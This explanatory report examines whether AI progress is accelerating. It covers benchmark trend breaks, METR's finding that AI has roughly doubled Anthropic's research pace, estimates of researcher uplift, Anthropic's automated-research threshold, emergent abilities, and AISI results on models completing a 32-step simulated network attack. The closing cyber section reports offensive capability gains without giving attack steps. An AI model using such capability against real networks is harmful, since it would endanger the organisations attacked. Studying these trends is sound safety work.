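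The timing of the acceleration is a problem for any explanation based on reasoning models, because some estimates place it before those models were released. The ECI's breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. Fitting two lines to METR's time horizons can give a break in February or March 2024, though Epoch AI's estimate is October.

The early date may partly come from the fitting method. Two lines that meet at a point can't show a jump, so a jump in the data can make the steeper line start too early. Suppose the frontier rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 5 points in September 2024 and then rises by 14 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards, the 5-point gap narrows by 8 points a year and closes after about seven and a half months. The lines therefore meet in early 2024, even though nothing changed until September.

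This can't be the whole explanation, because progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, which looks like a much smaller acceleration when compared with those 11 points than with the non-reasoning average of 6 points a year.

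The finding that the first year was slow depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of about 121 to 130. If that score were 122 instead of 126, the year's gain would be 4.5 points. GPT-4 was also well ahead of other companies' models when it came out, so much of the progress in 2023 was competitors catching up, which doesn't raise the frontier.

Some people suspect that developers were already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time. Earlier use of reinforcement learning could explain why progress accelerated before reasoning models were released. This is plausible, but confirming it would require details of how companies trained their models in early 2024. Better training data could also explain the acceleration.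 The evidence for acceleration in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one cause.

### Was there another break in 2026?

Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 as linear, meaning it sees no further acceleration. OpenAI has since reported a slightly higher rate on its internal version of the ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news article about OpenAI's November 2026 update on research acceleration, *The jagged frontier*, gives the rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original.

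The difference between 14 and 16.4 may have more to do with dates than with the index. A line through the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 16.7 points a year. The slope for the earlier records, from o1-mini to GPT-5, is 14.0, which suggests an acceleration of 19%. Without o1-mini, the earlier slope falls to 11.4 and the apparent acceleration rises to 46%. Because the result depends so much on one model, the data are too thin to establish a new break.

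A fairer test leaves the 2026 data out of the fit. A line fitted to the reasoning models that set records up to December 2025 rises 13.1 points a year. The table compares its predictions with the scores of the models that set records afterwards.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 157.2 | 158.6 | 1.3 |
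| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.0 | 161.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 160.7 | 162.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 163.8 | 166 | 2.2 |

By September, the frontier was about two months ahead of the old trend. The trend's predictions were all too low after February, which may indicate a faster rate. But the leading models' scores are uncertain by about 3 points in either direction and may all be too high at once, so the rate may not have changed.

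A more recent score could indicate acceleration. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists 173 as the best ECI so far, without naming the model or giving a date. The line fitted to models up to December 2025 wouldn't reach 173 until about May 2027. However, Epoch AI has changed its method since September, so the 173 could be either a revised score for Astra or a score for a newer model. Until the older models' scores from the same edition are available for comparison, the 173 isn't good evidence of acceleration.

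Todd considered the question in spring 2026, soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Outside estimates put Mythos at around 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly on trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. The outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results aren't independent. They differ because the outside estimates compare Mythos with every company's models, while Anthropic's index compares it only with Anthropic's.

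A company that has fallen behind can accelerate without moving the frontier any faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up. Epoch AI's table supports this for part of the period. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the frontier in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between those dates, and about 3 of those points closed the gap. Catching up can't explain the gains Anthropic made after it took the lead. METR's faster rate for the company in that later period depends partly on unreleased models.

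Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was much larger. Anthropic couldn't keep enlarging its models that quickly, so this would produce a one-time jump. He considered it less likely that Mythos had learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the gain. He proposed watching whether the next one or two major releases also beat the trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did, but by the small margins shown in the table.

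### Revenue as an independent check

Todd also looked at revenue, which he considers the hardest benchmark to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but businesses will pay more only if they expect something useful in return. Revenue also covers work that other benchmarks leave out. The leading companies' combined revenue grew faster each year from 2024 to early 2026, although Todd attributed this largely to Anthropic's rising share of the total.

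Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could continue, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. He also noted that the price of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. That shows demand growing faster than supply, which can happen even if models improve at a constant rate, because businesses take time to adopt tools that are already good enough.

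Todd suggested watching what happens once Anthropic earns most of the revenue. As Anthropic's share rises, growth in total revenue can approach the company's long-run rate of tenfold a year, but it can't exceed that rate unless at least one company's growth speeds up. New customers or higher prices could cause that speed-up, so revenue can corroborate an acceleration in capability but can't establish one.

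## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but people outside the company can't check by how much. The best evidence is METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and concluded that AI now causes most of the speed-up. If so, each advance helps produce the next, and the pace could keep rising.

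### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed the team test scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount figures, staff surveys, and estimates of how much its training methods had improved. Zvi notes that the team wrote a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted before publication.

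The main measurement uses the AECI, which is based partly on results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its points aren't equivalent to ECI points. The AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR's central estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.9, but other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

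METR's broader judgment that the pace of progress has roughly doubled also draws on the interviews and the unpublished evidence, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR wrote in its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it would have found a large acceleration surprising. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a doubling would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the team came to believe in the doubling anyway, though some disagreement remained.

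METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. On its own, AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

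The timing doesn't fit this explanation easily. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic was fairly confident of the same thing in August, and its system card for Mythos Preview credited the gains it could identify to human research. For AI to be the main driver now, it would have to have replaced those causes without much change in the slope. That could happen if a burst of human discoveries faded just as AI became more useful, but the original causes may also still be driving progress. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking otherwise. Anthropic also redacted the name of a non-AI factor that one of its researchers favoured as the explanation.

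METR had some independence. It runs on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Its conclusions deserve more weight than a company's claims about itself, but less than a result that other researchers can reproduce.

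### Other explanations for the faster scores

Anthropic's progress may have jumped once, when it built the Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate. Zvi's argument against this depends on results from unreleased models, which may contain fewer independent data points than it seems. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, two of these results have the same dates as public models, so they may come from different versions of those models. They score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

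dprkay also refitted METR's graph to allow for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. On a baseline of 15 points a year, that is about 25 points a year instead of 29. So a jump can explain part of METR's result, but this analysis still leaves a substantial acceleration. It also fits a simple story in which Mythos was an unusually large advance and then helped Anthropic's researchers to work faster. The fits are informal, though, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

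Anthropic may also have been catching up with other developers. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the later rate is 29 points a year in both cases, the earlier rate would have to be about 21 instead of 15. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores exaggerate the earlier rate and 1.9 is more accurate. The public frontier has sped up only slightly in 2026, if at all, which supports the 1.4 figure.

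A company's weaker models can also catch up with its stronger ones. dprkay found that Anthropic's models outside the Mythos line had recently improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. If both rates held, the other models would eventually overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic now trains these smaller models partly on Mythos's outputs, which would speed up their progress only until they caught up.

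METR's caution about a slow baseline applies here too. In the past year, Anthropic matched the progress of a two-year period that ran from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If progress in that period was unusually slow, the ratio exaggerates the acceleration.

Finally, Anthropic has spent much more on research. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But a company that steadily adds people and chips should progress at a steady rate, because the extra effort goes into harder problems. Hiring could explain a doubling of that rate only if it had sped up or the new staff were unusually good. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's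 report, two mentioned hiring as a cause of the acceleration, and one of them considered it the biggest. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $900.9 billion of mostly computing capacity, but these commitments are largely for future years and can't explain past progress.

Some of that spending goes on AI research assistance. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs excluding share-based pay. Internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. So AI and spending are partly the same explanation for the acceleration. If the acceleration came from using AI more, rather than from using better AI, it will end when Anthropic can't afford to keep increasing its use. Another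 eight months of growth at this rate would take internal use to more than 60,000 times January's level.

### From a doubled rate to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. She estimates an uplift of roughly tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day, as if AI let them think, read, talk and type ten times faster. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

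Her argument has three steps. The first separates training compute from better methods, which together determine effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year at the baseline rate, with a threefold increase from training compute and another threefold from better methods. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold a year. If training compute still grows threefold, methods have to supply a 27-fold increase, which is three threefold gains in a year instead of one. In general:

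required speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth from compute / growth from methods)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. The speed-up is 3x if compute and methods contribute equally, and 2.5x if methods contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

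research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. A 2- to 3-fold speed-up therefore requires a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose Anthropic had to double its research labour every year to sustain the old pace, and hired people at that rate. If methods improve twice as fast, labour has to double every six months. New staff still supply only one doubling a year, so AI has to supply the other, and its uplift must double every year to sustain the faster pace. After six months, an uplift of 4 to 9 would have become about 6 to 13. Cotra settles on about 10 but considers much higher or lower values plausible.

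The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts by assuming that the overall rate has doubled and that compute and methods contribute equally, then changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the third step.

| Assumption | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | 9 |
| AI causes only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
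| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 5.0 | 25 |
| Experiment compute is double its old trend | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Labour matters slightly more than compute (exponent 0.55) | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Labour matters much less than compute (exponent 0.3) | 3.0 | 39 |

METR considers overall ratios of both 1.3 and 3 plausible, and that range alone means the uplift could be anywhere from about 3 to 25. The derivation also assumes that equal gains on the AECI mean equal percentage gains in effective compute. If a point near the top of the index represents a smaller percentage gain than a point lower down, the true acceleration is smaller and every uplift in the table is too high. Finally, the derivation assumes that Anthropic's own researchers found the improvements, but outside companies supply some training tasks, so faster progress could partly reflect their work.

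Cotra's general point is more robust than her specific number. As long as researchers' labour is only one of several inputs to AI progress, and AI has not sped up the others, it must speed up labour more than overall progress.

Anthropic once thought the requirement was far higher. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress through researchers' productivity would take a roughly 40-fold uplift, about ten times what its staff reported. It didn't publish the full calculation, but the last row of the table gives almost the same answer. If 40-fold is right, even the highest uplifts reported by Anthropic's staff are too low for AI to have doubled the pace. Either Anthropic's estimate in April was too high, or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

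### What do staff reports and code output suggest?

Anthropic's staff gave a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae notes that people answered them with little effort and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also warned that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

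METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a six- to eightfold gain in value.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted even the earlier figure of 4. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he proposed a test for such figures. If the uplift were fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to trade it for technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings. He thought it very unlikely that its models were that useful.

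Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the uplift from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and that AI didn't speed up anything else. In the simplest model, output depends on coding and other work in proportion to the time each used to take:

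uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

Kwa then let code substitute for other work more or less easily. With g for how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, M for the growth in code output, and σ for how easily one kind of work replaces the other, the equations are:

uplift = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

Extra code is of little use without more of everything else if σ is below 1, but if σ is above 1, researchers can get more done by writing code in place of other work. Kwa found that the choice of σ hardly matters when code output has grown eightfold, because a high g then goes with code being less useful, and the two effects nearly cancel.

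The quality of the code affects the estimate more. Kwa estimated that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, though he called this figure "sketchy". If it is right, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code they don't need because it has become easy or fun. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was 2.5, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusions.

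Code output has since grown much more. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa's equations give very different results for an increase that large.

| Substitutability (σ) | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code | Time spent coding, with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
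| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 84% |

The estimate is no longer robust, since it ranges from half of Cotra's figure to almost all of it. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would narrow the range. The raw figure is also doubtful, because a rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter is extraordinary, even allowing for the different baselines, and because people can read and trim a smaller share of the code as AI writes more of it. Kwa's allowance for longer code lowers the middle estimate from 6.7 to 5.

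Kwa guessed that overall progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5, compared with Cotra's 10. He used Greenblatt's formula, in which overall progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Unlike Cotra's estimate, the formula doesn't separate out training compute or allow for problems getting harder during the acceleration, and the two figures differ mainly for these reasons. An uplift of 5 would be more than enough for a doubling by Kwa's estimate, but only about half of what Cotra thinks Anthropic needs.

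### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research, which Zinner describes in detail. A single model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it through the overall pace of progress, if four things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year.
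2. The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without that help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's figure of 1.9 is hard to apply because of the second condition. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period, but METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20% above that average, the figure would fall to 1.6. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

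Anthropic's own assessments changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August | Public Risk Report | Acceleration of less than 2 |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just under 2, but plausibly higher |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
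| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected models |

Anthropic's public and private August reports gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that the speedup hadn't yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because, although the public version was literally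 correct, readers couldn't have guessed how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. METR also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

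Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, followed on 26 October. In it, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, it amended the warning to admit that this had already happened. The company was still saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic removed that statement and declared the threshold met.

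The last two rows of the table are consistent because one is Anthropic's judgment about a model it had just released and the other is about where its research as a whole was heading. But the determination is hard to check because it relies on expectations. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how fast it expected them to improve, or when. It also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including its forecasts for future models.

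The policy's plans for this situation include keeping detailed records of critical development work and using AI to search them for threats from people or other AI systems. In the new filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement from the company. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against the policy. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

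### A one-time doubling or compounding acceleration?

When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it also implied that it expects the acceleration to grow, since that is one of the policy's conditions. METR's figures can't yet show whether the acceleration will grow.

AI can keep accelerating its own development only if each new model speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next advance. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next advance takes 1.5 times as much work, the next generation also takes six months and progress is steady. If the next advance takes only 1.2 times as much work, the next generation takes 4.8 months and, if both factors stay the same, the one after that takes 3.8.

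The most direct evidence would be AECI scores for the next few models. This table compares a constant rate of 29 points a year with one that starts at 29 and doubles over the following year.

| Months from now | Gain at a constant rate | Gain if the rate doubles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |

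If scores are uncertain by about 3 points, as they are for the leading models on the ECI, even this strong acceleration would be difficult to detect for at least six months. A slower acceleration could take more than a year to detect. dprkay suspects that progress has already sped up in a similar way, to about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, though its AECI trend is a single straight line after October 2025.

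A rise in reported uplift from 6-fold to 12-fold wouldn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's progress is accelerating. If Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, AI's uplift has to keep growing just to keep progress at its new rate.

Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams using its newest model or the previous one, with equal budgets for computing and AI use, and comparing how much the teams improve training. METR has run a randomised trial of this general kind. Kwa recalls that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR could not repeat the trial later because many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Comparing two models avoids that problem because every team uses AI. By repeating the experiment with each new model, Anthropic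 could measure whether the gain from one model to the next was growing, and whether it was large enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the work.

Bottlenecks could also stop the compounding. METR saw no evidence of a significant one in methods, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it learned more and isn't confident of its conclusion. The most obvious potential bottleneck is people. If they still have to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. An uplift of 12 would mean that this share was already below 8.3%. For uplift to rise much further, AI would have to take over the remaining decisions about what to try and which results to trust. The first significant improvement to model training that AI makes without human help would therefore be stronger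 evidence of compounding than another doubling in the uplift that staff report.

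## Why do some abilities appear suddenly?

The first time an AI system improves model training without human help will look like a sudden event, even if earlier models improved steadily. People call an ability sudden in three situations. A test score can jump while the skill behind it rises smoothly. The skill itself can jump when a model learns to do something it couldn't do before. And the effect on the world can jump while scores and skills stay on trend, for example when a model becomes cheaper than the person who used to do the work.

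### How smooth progress produces a sudden score

Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model completes each step with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model then completes the whole task with probability p^32.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Average steps before the first mistake | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 7 |
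| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 | 14 |
| 98% | 52.4% | 23.3 | 34 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 | 69 |

From the first row to the third, reliability per step rises by only 8 percentage points, but success on the whole task rises from one attempt in 29 to more than half. A tester who scored single steps would report modest gains from 90%, while one who counted only finished tasks would report near-total failure followed by a breakthrough.

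The last column uses the formula ln(0.5) / ln(p) from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. If errors fall from 2% to 1% to 0.5%, scores on a benchmark of short tasks rise by 1 point and then half a point, which looks like a slowdown, even though task length roughly doubles both times.

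A model's reliability can change during a task, and models sometimes correct their mistakes, but the formula accounts for neither. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 steps without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run wouldn't have fallen below half until step 69. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some. Making models larger didn't reduce this effect, but training them to reason did. But when METR read a sample of failed attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that models had become much better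 at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's time horizons. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's results it is only about a fifth. The risk may fall as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, a model might be 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 80% on the others. Its average risk of failure would be over 10% on the first step but only about 2% per step between steps 10 and 20, because most of the attempts still going by then would be on easy tasks. So the 32-step calculation explains why scores can rise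 suddenly, but gives only a rough estimate of a real model's chances of success.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden abilities are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

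People can badly misjudge a flat score. The largest GPT-3, for example, scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google later scored above chance with a model of the same general design that was about three times as large.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the leaps came mostly from the scoring rules. If a model has to get every digit of a five-digit sum right, its score is roughly its reliability per digit to the fifth power. Reliability of 50%, 80% and 95% per digit gives scores of 3%, 33% and 77%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the scores improved gradually instead of leaping. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models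 scored above chance after all. In a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't need to get a long string of digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice is also scored all-or-nothing. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and splits the rest equally between three wrong ones, it gets the question wrong. A small rise to 26% is enough for it to answer correctly.

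Later studies found sudden improvements that remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the pattern remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. But scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so this is evidence that improvement starts suddenly, not that models master the tests suddenly.

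*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also rejects the claim that the leaps disappear under better metrics. It lists several tasks where they remain, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points, on sums with up to 35 digits, and tested them on sums with 40. Most runs either learned a general method or clearly failed to. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The successful and failed runs remained distinct groups under a continuous measure of error.

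Developers can't afford to train their largest models many times, so a steady rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. If that chance is 30%, 45% and 60% at three successive sizes, a company that trains one model at each size may well see the first two fail and the third succeed. It would then report that the ability appeared suddenly at the third size, even though the first model could have succeeded instead.

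Their evidence from real language models is narrower. They reset the final layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the text, some versions scored almost zero and others 25% or more. But the versions near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the experiment shows a leap in handling the format more than in knowledge.

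*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Researchers disagree partly because they define "emergent" differently. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The scoring rule explains the suddenness in many of the original examples, especially in arithmetic, but not all.

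### Does a leap matter if it comes only from the scoring?

A sudden jump in scores matters if people need the whole task done. Counting wrong digits shows that a model's arithmetic improved gradually, but a company paying an invoice needs every digit to be right. That company should therefore find the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, more useful. The jump in that score from 3% to 77% is real, even though the underlying improvement was gradual.

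Other tasks have value when partly done. A translation with one wrong word is still useful, and a programmer can finish a program that is 90% complete. Whether a task has a sharp threshold can also depend on who is using the AI system. If the system can do most of a network attack, a skilled hacker can finish it, so skilled hackers benefit steadily as the system improves, while novices gain little until it can complete the attack on its own.

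Repeated attempts lower the threshold. In the 32-step example, a model with 95% reliability per step succeeds on 19% of attempts but has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Even at 90% reliability per step, the chance of at least one success in ten is 29%. An attacker may need only one success, while a business that can't check the results needs nearly every attempt to succeed.

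These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't, and trying again doesn't help if a model always gets stuck in the same place. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

### The 32-step network exercise

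The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has results from before and after models first completed TLO, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The table combines figures from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The budget is the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt.

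| Model | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview (May 2026) | | | 6 of 10 |

A count of completions alone would have shown no progress until April 2026. By then, the average number of steps completed at the smaller budget had risen almost sixfold in 18 months, and the best single attempt in AISI's earlier study had completed 22 steps. The rising average showed well in advance that completions were coming, but not when.

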